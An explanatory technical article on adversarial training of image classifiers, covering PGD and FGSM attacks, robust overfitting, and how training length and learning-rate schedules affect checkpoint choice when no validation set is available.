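# Selecting training length and learning rate for adversarial robustness without a validation set

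## Adversarial training and the choice to be made

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, resist small input changes intended to cause mistakes. In ordinary training, a classifier predicts a label for each picture, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to move the prediction towards the correct label. In adversarial training, an attack first alters the picture's pixels slightly so that the current model does worse, and the model then learns from the altered picture with the original label. Engineers have to decide how long to train and how large the weight adjustments should be at each stage. Both decisions strongly affect how robust the finished model is, and engineers usually make them by testing candidate models on labelled pictures that weren't used in training. Sometimes there are no such pictures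 to spare, so they have to decide another way.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the harm done by small changes to their combined effect across many inputs. Digital images often store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. The limit ε on each input stays the same as images get larger, but the total shift grows with n, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

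### The objective and the attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its label, δ is the change to the picture, and θ stands for the weights of the model f. The loss ℓ is a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that worst change. The set Δ of allowed changes is the threat model. For images, it commonly contains every δ that changes each pixel value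 by at most ε (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε), with ε = 8/255 as one example. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Adversarial Training*, add the condition that every pixel value in the altered picture must stay between 0 and 1.

The symbol 𝔼 with the subscript 𝒟 means an average over every picture the model might meet. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has those pictures. What a computer works on is the version that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) give in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, a sum over the training examples:

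$$\min_{\theta}\; \big(L_1(\theta) + L_2(\theta) + \dots + L_M(\theta)\big)$$

Lᵢ(θ) is the highest loss that any allowed change can produce on the i-th of M training examples. Adversarial training minimizes the sum of these M losses in place of the average worst-case loss over the data distribution. Most of the difficulty in choosing a training length comes from this substitution, because a model can have a very low sum and still have a high average.

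For a deep network the inner maximization has no exact formula either, so attacks approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced and which takes a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the most harmful allowed change would move each value the full distance ε in the direction that raises the loss, so only the sign of each gradient entry would matter. For two-class logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst change exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so FGSM's single step can miss the worst change.

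Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh after each:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\Delta}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Projected gradient descent increases the loss by descending on its negative. If a step takes the change δ outside the threat model, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest allowed change. When the threat model allows each pixel to change by at most ε, Π clips every entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. The attack often starts from a random allowed change, and several random restarts usually improve the approximation of the maximum loss.

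This example shows the arithmetic of one step on three pixel values, with ε = 8 and α = 2. All quantities except the gradient are in units of 1/255.

| Original value | Change so far | Gradient | Change after the step | Change after projection | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +7 | +0.31 | +9 | +8 | 128 |
| 200 | −3 | −0.02 | −5 | −5 | 195 |
| 3 | −2 | −1.40 | −4 | −3 | 0 |

The pixel that began at 120 changes by more than the limit of 8, so its change is cut back to 8. The pixel that began at 200 stays within the limit. The nearly black pixel is limited instead by 0, the lowest value a pixel can have. Gradients of −0.02 and −1.40 produce steps of equal length because the update uses only the gradient's sign.

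The full training procedure, as Wong, Rice and Kolter describe it, goes through the training examples one at a time. For each example, it starts δ at zero or at a random value, takes N steps of PGD against the current model, and then updates the weights once on the altered image. Because the attack targets the current weights, the same image is altered differently each time it comes up. Training with N attack steps per example typically takes about N times as long as ordinary training, so any method of choosing settings that needs several full runs multiplies a training time that is already long.

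### What there is to choose

The learning rate sets how strongly each update changes the weights. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a rate of 0.3 adjusts them three times as strongly as a rate of 0.1. Too high a rate makes the updates overshoot, and too low a rate can make training so slow that it seems to have stalled. The attack's step size α is a separate setting that controls how much each attack step changes the pixels. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. With 1,000 examples and an update after every batch of 50, an epoch has 20 updates.

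The learning rate is usually lowered during training, either gradually or in sudden drops at preset epochs. This is called learning-rate decay. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a schedule that drops the rate at epochs 100 and 150. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, often at the end of an epoch. A run of 200 epochs that saves one checkpoint per epoch produces 200 models to choose from, and a second such run with a different decay schedule adds 200 more.

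The standard way to choose a checkpoint and settings is to divide the labelled examples into three sets. The training set is for fitting the weights. The hold-out set, which many authors call the validation set, is only for comparing checkpoints and settings. The test set is only for computing the final reported figure. For ordinary training, the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes stopping once the error on the hold-out set begins to rise and keeping the weights that gave the smallest error there.

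The textbook chapter *Fundamentals of machine learning*, in Deep Learning with R, explains why the data are split into three groups rather than two. It treats tuning as a kind of learning, because each time an engineer changes a setting after looking at a score, a little information about the scored examples leaks into the model. Doing this once does hardly any harm, but after many changes the score overestimates the model's performance, and only examples that played no part in any decision can give an unbiased estimate. Rice, Wong and Kolter raise the same objection to picking the best adversarially trained checkpoint by its score on the test set.

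For a robust model, the held-out pictures have to be attacked too, because error on unattacked pictures doesn't measure robustness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy were already doing this in 2014. They used the error on attacked validation pictures to choose the number of epochs, then trained again for that many epochs on all 60,000 examples, including those they had held back. The final model learns from all the data, but the method requires a second training run and labelled examples to hold out during the first.

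### The gap between training data and new data

Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and robust error is the remaining share. One can compute it on any labelled pictures. Write R_train for robust accuracy on the training examples and R_new for robust accuracy on new examples from the same source, under the same attack and the same threat model. The difference between them is the robust generalization gap G, a quantity that a good deal of current work, such as Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, tries to shrink. So:

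$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{train}} - G$$

This identity is true by definition and explains nothing by itself, but it separates what one can measure from what one can't. Anyone with the training set can compute R_train, but computing G directly requires new labelled examples, which are missing when there is no hold-out set.

Suppose a run of 200 epochs has left two checkpoints, with the following invented figures:

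| | R_train | G | R_new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A, epoch 100 | 60% | 8 points | 52% |
| Checkpoint B, epoch 200 | 85% | 40 points | 45% |

B is the worse model, but anyone who sees only the training column will choose it. Its robust accuracy on the training examples is 25 points higher than A's, but its gap G is 32 points larger, so its robust accuracy on new images is 7 points lower. In general, longer training helps on new data only while R_train rises faster than G.

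The numbers are made up, but the pattern is common. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes how the model performs best on test data at some epoch and then gradually gets worse, while its robust error on the training data keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Choosing a checkpoint from training examples alone therefore requires more than taking the highest R_train. It also requires either a reason to believe that G stays roughly constant across the candidates or another measurable quantity that changes when G does.

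### The attack and the images attacked

Every robustness figure depends on which attack somebody ran and on which images they ran it. The two can vary independently, and a mistake in either one usually pushes the figure up. Here is checkpoint B again, with two more invented numbers:

| Robust accuracy of checkpoint B | Weak attack (one FGSM step) | Strong attack (many PGD steps, several restarts) |
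|---|---|---|
| Training images | 91% | 85% |
| Held-out images | 54% | 45% |

A weak attack overstates robust accuracy because it misses harmful changes that a stronger attack would find. If an attack finds an allowed change that fools the model, the model is not robust on that picture, but finding none doesn't prove that it is robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy for the same pictures, and a stronger attack can only bring the limit closer. Wong, Rice and Kolter point to many defences that looked sound until someone attacked them harder. Even PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but they allowed that isolated changes with a far higher loss might exist.

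Training images give too high a figure for a different reason. The model has spent the whole run learning to resist attacks on those images, and a stronger attack does not fix this. In the table, replacing FGSM with PGD on the training images lowers the figure by 6 points to 85%, still 40 points above the figure for held-out images. AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that has become the usual benchmark, would give a more reliable figure for the training images, but the gap between training and held-out images would remain unknown. The reverse mistake is to use a weak attack on held-out images. This gives 54%, which looks like a proper held-out result but is 9 points too high.

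A statement of robust accuracy should give the threat model as well as the attack. An accuracy of 50% when each pixel can change by up to 8/255 is a much stronger result than 50% at 2/255.

### Why there may be no hold-out set

The most obvious reason to go without a validation set is a shortage of labels. *Datasets*, a lesson in Google's introductory machine learning course, calls dividing the examples a zero-sum game, since each one used for testing is one fewer to train on. With only a few hundred labelled examples, both sets end up small. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, note that in ordinary training on partly mislabelled data, a large hold-out set weakens the model, while a small one may lead to a poor choice of checkpoint. With 100 held-out images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points,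 uncomfortably close to the 7-point difference between A and B.

Even developers with plenty of labelled data may want to train on all of it. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier theory, that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple mathematical models of the data. Holding out an example may therefore hurt performance more than it would in ordinary training. Developers may want to use all their data in ordinary training too, and *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stopping rule for ordinary models that needs no held-out examples.

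The choice is hardest when labelled examples exist but differ from the data the model will meet in use, because a hold-out set is a good guide only if it resembles that data. For example, a classifier may be meant for a camera that nobody has installed yet, while all the labelled pictures come from an older camera with different lighting. Even a careful measurement of robust accuracy on held-out pictures would only estimate robust accuracy on new pictures from the old camera. The checkpoint that does best on those may not do best on pictures from the new camera.

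## How training length and learning rate determine robust accuracy

Robust overfitting can greatly reduce a model's robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues measured this reduction on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained a wide residual network, a common kind of image classifier, against ten-step PGD, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The learning rate began at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150.

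Robust error on the test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate drop, then climbed to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs. The final model misclassified about 820 more of the 10,000 attacked test images than the best checkpoint did, although its robust error on the training images was lower. Error on unattacked test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a developer who tracked only ordinary accuracy would have thought the extra epochs had helped.

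Rice and colleagues found the 43.2% by looking at the test set, so it is slightly too favourable. That can't explain a difference of 8 points, though, because on a smaller network, a checkpoint they chose using 1,000 held-out images came within 0.2 points of the best one.

### Robust overfitting on other data

The same rise appeared on every dataset tested: SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and ImageNet (1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs). The experiments also used a second threat model, ℓ₂, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Under ℓ₂, an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

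| Dataset | Threat model | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 per pixel | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| SVHN | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 points |
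| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂ (the paper gives conflicting limits) | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 points |

For the ImageNet rows, Rice and colleagues continued training published robust models instead of starting from scratch, at a learning rate that was or soon became 0.001. The robust error of the model for changes of 4/255 started at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% and then rose much higher. Its standard deviation over the last five epochs was almost 9 points, so the figure of 22.8 points is rough.

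Results on SVHN show that robust overfitting can occur without a drop in the learning rate if the rate is already low. Training on SVHN began at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and robust overfitting set in before the rate dropped. Under the ℓ₂ threat model, test error began to rise after the ninth epoch.

Robust test error still rises late in training when the network is bigger. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust test error to 41.8% and the final one to 48.8%, leaving a gap of 7 points. At every width that Rice and colleagues tried, the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error had a higher robust error on the training images than the final model did, as in the invented example of checkpoints A and B.

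Another approach is to regularize the model, which limits how closely it can fit the training set, and then train to the end. Rice and colleagues tried this with cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training picture, and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. On a smaller network, final robust error was 48.8% with cutout and 49.1% with mixup, compared with 46.9% for plain adversarial training stopped early. Both results also depend on a well-chosen setting, such as a patch length of 14 pixels for cutout, so these methods replace the choice of a stopping point with another choice that needs data.

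### Sharp drops and smooth schedules

Since the trouble on CIFAR-10 began right after a sudden drop in the learning rate, a gentler decline might seem safer. Rice and colleagues compared five schedules on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, a residual network of 18 layers (ResNet-18):

- **Piecewise:** 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150, for 200 epochs.
- **Multiple:** 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs.
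- **Linear:** 0.1 for 100 epochs, a straight-line fall to 0.01 over the next 50, then 0.01 for another 50.
- **Cosine:** a smooth curve from 0.1 down to 0 over 200 epochs.
- **Cyclic:** a straight-line rise from 0 to 0.2 over the first two-fifths of the run, then a straight-line fall back to 0, for 200 epochs.

The gentler schedules gave smoother error curves, but the models still overfitted, and none of their checkpoints matched the best one from the piecewise schedule. A single sharp drop in the learning rate produces a sudden improvement in robust error, and spreading the drop over many epochs weakens that improvement. Unlike the others, the cyclic schedule produced its best checkpoint near the end of the run. Stretching it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final model worse.

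Rice and colleagues then varied the three numbers that define a sharp drop: when it happens, the rate before it and the rate after it. These are some of their results, again for the lowest robust test error in each run:

| Epoch of the drop | Rate before | Rate after | Lowest robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 46.7% |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 47.4% |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 46.9% |
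| 100 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 47.4% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 48.7% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 51.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 46.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 47.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 49.3% |

Moving the learning-rate drop forward by 40 epochs lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 points, as long as one could pick the best checkpoint afterwards. The learning rates mattered more. Starting at 0.5 reduced accuracy by 4.3 points, and dropping only to 0.05 reduced it by 2.6. Dropping a little further than usual, to 0.006, raised it by 0.7 points, though a difference that small between single figures may be partly luck. All these runs still overfitted after the drop.

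In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found a similar ranking with a stronger test that combined AutoAttack with another attack, MultiTargeted. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.80% when the learning rate dropped sharply twice, 47.49% with a cosine schedule and 47.73% with an exponential one. But for their largest network, trained with extra data and with averaged weights, the cosine schedule did better by 0.24 points. They also point out that smoother schedules make the result less sensitive to the exact stopping point, which helps a developer who has to guess it.

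### Doubling the number of epochs

Gowal and colleagues also varied the length of the run, both with CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. Their schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold halfway through the run and again at three-quarters, so a 400-epoch run stays at the initial rate for 200 epochs, while a 200-epoch run does so for 100.

| Epochs | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, with extra pictures |
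|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.25% | – |
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% |
| 800 | – | 56.98% |

Increasing training from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points without the extra images, and increasing it from 400 to 800 lowered it by 1.43 points with them. Gowal and colleagues were already stopping early, using the checkpoint from each run with the highest robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images, so the longer schedule made even the best checkpoint worse. The losses also look larger than chance, since ten repetitions of the standard run had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points in both settings.

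The same number of epochs can mean very different amounts of training in different papers. The best length is 200 epochs without extra data and 400 with it, but the model is trained on each original image about 200 times in both cases. This is because Gowal and colleagues count 50,000 images as one epoch when they use extra data, and only half of those come from CIFAR-10. The 400-epoch run also makes only 19,500 weight updates, compared with 78,000 in the 200-epoch run, because its batches are eight times larger.

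The best point to stop a run also varies between setups. Rice and colleagues had their lowest error shortly after the first learning-rate drop. Gowal and colleagues used a very similar network and the same drops, at epochs 100 and 150. They report that a run took about 90 minutes and that accuracy on held-out images peaked after 75. That is around epoch 167, after the second drop, so stopping just after the first would have been too early.

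Averaging the weights makes robust accuracy less sensitive to when training stops. Gowal and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during training and used it in place of the latest weights. This raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points on CIFAR-10, and the accuracy stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs.

### Curvature and the spread of the weights

Why would a lower learning rate help at first and do harm later? Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, which they revised in 2026, look for the answer in how the weights move during training. Each update uses a small random batch of pictures, so the weights never settle completely. They jitter around a central point, more widely in some directions than in others. Let σᵢ² be the variance of this jitter along direction i, and let λᵢ be the curvature of the robust training loss in that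 direction, which says how steeply the loss climbs as the weights move away from the centre. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, the jitter adds on average this much to it:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2$$

Xu and Zhang call this the curvature-weighted variance. It is one term in an upper bound they prove for the robust loss on new data. The bound is PAC-Bayesian, so it applies to the average loss over a distribution of possible weights rather than to the loss for a single setting of them. Its other main terms are the robust loss on the training set, the effect of the distribution's centre lying away from the reference point, and a penalty for how far the distribution has moved from one fixed before training.

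When the jitter has reached a steady state, they can write each part of the sum in terms of the learning rate η:

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{2-\eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)}$$

Here γᵢ is the variance of the gradient from batch to batch along direction i. The momentum κ is the share of each update that carries over to the next, and it was 0.9 in their experiments. The formula holds only when λᵢ is below 2(1 + κ)/η. Above that limit, each update overshoots by more than the last and the weights diverge. With κ = 0.9, the curvature limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001.

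Their account of robust overfitting then runs as follows.

1. At the initial rate of 0.1, the limit on curvature keeps the model in fairly flat regions of the loss. Training and test error both level off.
2. The rate drops tenfold. Curvature and gradient noise stay about the same for a while, but the jitter shrinks quickly, most of all along the sharp directions. The curvature-weighted variance falls, and so does robust error on new pictures.
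3. The lower rate permits much higher curvature. Xu and Zhang argue that a model can't reach a very low robust training loss without high curvature in some directions, so further training takes it there.
4. Curvature and gradient noise keep growing. The curvature-weighted variance rises again, and robust error on new pictures rises with it, while training error goes on falling.

An example with two directions shows the sizes involved. The starting values are invented, but the later growth matches Xu and Zhang's measurements on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 100 and 150, they found that the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold.

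| Stage | Direction | Curvature λ | Noise γ | Jitter σ² | λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop, η = 0.1 | sharp | 19 | 0.40 | 0.0211 | 0.400 |
| | flat | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.0526 | 0.100 |
| Soon after the drop, η = 0.01 | sharp | 19 | 0.40 | 0.0011 | 0.021 |
| | flat | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.0050 | 0.010 |
| 50 epochs later, η = 0.01 | sharp | 76 | 0.80 | 0.0007 | 0.050 |
| | flat | 7.6 | 0.38 | 0.0026 | 0.019 |

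The loss added by the jitter in the weights, which is half the sum of the last column, is 0.250 before the learning rate drops, 0.015 soon after the drop and 0.035 fifty epochs later. It more than doubles in the last stage even though the jitter keeps shrinking. The curvature of 76 is also twice the highest value at which the weights would have stayed stable at the old learning rate.

In this example, the increase in gradient noise raises the term more than the increase in curvature does. If only the noise had doubled, the term would have reached 0.031. If only the curvature had quadrupled, it would have reached just 0.017, because higher curvature also narrows the jitter. The final value is still far below the value before the drop. The term can explain why robustness declines after a drop, but it can't by itself rank a checkpoint from before the drop against one from long after.

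The penalty for moving the distribution of weights changes much less. It contains the logarithm of the jitter, so a tenfold drop in the learning rate raises it only modestly, and in the measurements it then stayed roughly level until the next drop. The curvature-weighted variance is therefore the term whose changes match the timing of the test curve.

Comparisons with other kinds of training support this account. In ordinary training, which doesn't show this kind of decline, curvature and noise also grew after the first drop but fell almost to zero after the second. Xu and Zhang also measured adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the weights in a harmful direction during training so that the model ends up in flatter regions. With this method, curvature and noise grew much less and robust accuracy on new data was better, though the training loss stayed high. These results are evidence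 that the quantities move together. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the measurements cover at most the 20 sharpest directions out of millions and the theory assumes a locally bowl-shaped loss.

### A game between trainer and attacker

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) examine what the model learns from adversarial images, whereas Xu and Zhang examine its weights. They treat adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which performs the outer minimization, and an attacker, which performs the inner maximization. At a constant learning rate, the two can reach a balance in which robust accuracy stays about level. Lowering the rate strengthens the trainer and upsets this balance.

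Their explanation depends on non-robust features, which are patterns in the pixels that help predict the label but that a small allowed change can reverse. Suppose the attacker adds a faint pattern typical of cats to a training picture of a dog, and the model answers "cat". At a high learning rate, the trainer can't fit many such pictures individually. After the learning rate drops, it can, and the model learns to answer "dog" for this picture, which links the cat pattern to the label "dog".

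Before the drop, an attacker given a new picture of a cat had to add a pattern typical of some other animal to change the answer. After the drop, adding more of a cat pattern may be enough to change the answer to "dog", and such patterns are easy to find when starting from a cat. The false link improves accuracy on the training picture but makes the new picture easier to attack.

Wang and colleagues tested several predictions of this explanation. They collected altered training images that fooled the model at epoch 60 and tested checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards on them. These later checkpoints classified most of the images correctly if the learning rate had dropped, but fewer than 25% if it had stayed constant. The explanation also predicts that a model that used to mistake training dogs for cats will later mistake more test cats for dogs. The correlation between these two kinds of error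 grew after the learning rate dropped and was almost absent when it stayed constant.

They also varied the learning rate directly and found that robust overfitting began immediately after a drop, whichever epoch they chose for it, but didn't appear by the end of the run without one. Dividing the rate by larger factors at epoch 100, up to 20, made the overfitting steadily worse. To restore the balance, they built a method that combined a smaller drop, a stronger attack and an added term in the loss. It showed little or no robust overfitting even after 500 epochs.

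### What would tell the two explanations apart

The curvature account and the game account agree that a high learning rate prevents the model from fitting the altered training pictures too closely and that a low one allows it. Both can explain why a larger drop in the rate does more harm in the long run. They can also explain SVHN if the level of the rate matters rather than the drop, since training there started at an already low rate. The idea that a drop upsets a balance fits SVHN less well, because there was no earlier balance to upset.

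Xu and Zhang attribute the harm to curvature and gradient noise, while Wang and colleagues attribute it to the model fitting false links. Curvature and gradient noise contain no information about which classes the model will confuse, so Xu and Zhang's theory doesn't predict that it will mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats, but doesn't rule it out either. Fitting false links may be what makes the loss more sharply curved, in which case the two accounts describe one process at different levels. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work had found sharper loss surfaces during robust overfitting without establishing what caused them.

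An experiment could test whether curvature or false links better explain the decline in robustness by holding curvature down with adversarial weight perturbation, but training until the model classifies the old altered pictures correctly. If robustness on new pictures still declined, with the model mistaking cats for dogs and dogs for cats, false links would be the better explanation, whereas steady robustness would favor curvature. Another experiment could remove from training, at the moment of the drop, every picture on which the attack had been succeeding, and check whether curvature and test error still rise. The answer matters to a developer without held-out pictures, who can compute curvature from the training set but can't observe how the model confuses new cats and dogs.

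As a third explanation, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes the decline to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps the model rule out frogs and horses, but it also gives some support to the wrong vehicle. Once the robust training loss is fairly low, the model can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on details found in only one class. On a measure of how much the classes share features, a CIFAR-10 model scored 25.6 at its best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of the run. As with curvature, this shows that feature sharing and robust accuracy change together, but not which causes the other.

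### Perturbation size, optimizer and new classes

How much is at stake in the choice of length depends on the threat model. On CIFAR-10, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports little robust overfitting when each pixel may change by 2/255, and progressively more up to 8/255. Beyond that it becomes milder again:

| Limit per pixel in training | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Loss |
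|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 points |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 points |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |

Wang and colleagues found the same rise and fall, with the peak at about 10/255. They think a weak attack adds few misleading patterns for the model to fit, while a very strong one adds more than the model can fit, even at a low learning rate. However, the loss in percentage points shrinks at high limits mainly because the best robust accuracy is lower there. In each row of the table, the final model has lost between 10% and 12% of its best robust accuracy.

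The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how quickly robust accuracy rises. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights along the gradient. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales each matrix of updates to have about the same strength in every direction. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, switching between two threat models, and measured the share of images that withstood attacks under every one of three threat models. Muon reached 40–44% by epochs 10 to 15, when SGD was still at 25–35%. Later in the run, both were at about 40%.

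A fast start doesn't protect against a bad finish. These are the results of Yan and colleagues for some of the models that they trained in the same way:

| Network and data | Optimizer | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 40.37% | 35.07% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Muon | 39.27% | 37.83% |
| Wide residual network (34 layers, width 20), CIFAR-10 | SGD | 36.51% | 33.26% |
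| Wide residual network (34 layers, width 20), CIFAR-10 | Muon | 39.15% | 11.10% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SGD | 20.17% | 7.76% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Muon | 16.21% | 2.50% |

On the small network, Muon lost less robust accuracy than SGD. On the wide network, Muon's best checkpoint was better than SGD's, but its robust accuracy then fell 28 points, almost entirely because the model stopped withstanding one of the three kinds of attack. Testing only against attacks with the usual per-pixel limit would have shown a fall of about 2 points, from 39.99% to 37.87%. On ImageNet, SGD worked with an initial learning rate of 1.0, while Muon needed 0.0001. Yan and colleagues suspect that Muon's result there was weaker because it was poorly tuned. They recommend early stopping on held-out images for Muon as well. A training length and learning rate that suit SGD may not suit another optimizer.

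Prompt tuning raises a different difficulty. CLIP, a model that compares pictures with short texts, can classify a picture by finding the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Adversarial prompt tuning leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains only a few vectors that replace "a photo of a". Because the class name is still part of the text, the trained prompt can also be used for classes that weren't in the training set.

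In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tracked the robust loss of such a prompt during training on Caltech101, a set of pictures of everyday objects, with attacks limited to a change of 4/255 per pixel. Robust loss stayed stable on new pictures of the training classes. On other classes, it rose as training went on, and so did the gap between loss on attacked and unattacked pictures. They attribute this to shortcuts that defend the training classes against the attack but don't protect other classes. A hold-out set of the training classes would therefore have given no reason to stop.

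### Why length and learning rate belong together

A number of epochs says little without the schedule that goes with it. Rice and colleagues give a good example from training with FGSM, the one-step attack. With the piecewise schedule over 200 epochs, the best checkpoint had a robust error of 53.7%, and the final model was 6 points worse. With a cyclic schedule over only 50 epochs, the final model had an error of 53.22%, so there was no checkpoint to choose. This took careful selection of the number of epochs, since a shorter cycle left the model undertrained and a longer one brought robust overfitting back. (They had to keep the attack's steps small in the 200-epoch run to avoid catastrophic overfitting, a separate failure of one-step training.)

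The schedule also determines how much a developer can learn from one run. If the learning rate drops sharply at fixed epochs, the first 110 epochs of a 200-epoch run are the same as a 110-epoch run, so the saved checkpoints cover every shorter length. A cosine schedule depends on the total length, so testing another length requires training another model. For example, halfway through a 200-epoch cosine run the learning rate is still 0.05, whereas a 100-epoch run would have reached 0 by then.

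Published recipes often contain an unstated stopping decision. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, penalizes differences between a model's predictions on original and altered pictures. Its schedule first lowers the learning rate at epoch 75, and the public code stops after 76 epochs. When Rice and colleagues extended the run to 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that drop was still the best on the test set. With the longer schedule, which lowers the rate at epochs 100 and 150, robust error rose from 44.1% at its best to 50.6% at the end of training. Someone who copies the 76 epochs but moves the first drop to epoch 50 will train for 26 epochs at the lower rate instead of one.

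## Held-out robust accuracy and its cost

Any method of choosing a checkpoint without a hold-out set has to compete with a simple procedure that uses one. Before training, the developer sets aside a random sample of labelled images. After each epoch, the developer runs PGD on these images against the current model and records how many the model still classifies correctly. The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the highest score.

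Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and held out 1,000 of the 50,000 training images to choose a checkpoint. The checkpoint that did best on the held-out images had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The difference is 20 of the 10,000 test images.

"Early stopping" can mean ending the training run, which a held-out score can trigger, or cutting short the PGD steps that produce the training examples. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) distinguishes between the two.

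### Sampling error

A held-out score is an estimate from a sample. If the model's true robust accuracy is p and the n held-out images are a random sample, the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. About one score in twenty will differ from the true value by more than 3.1 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many images, so reducing it to 0.5 points requires 10,000.

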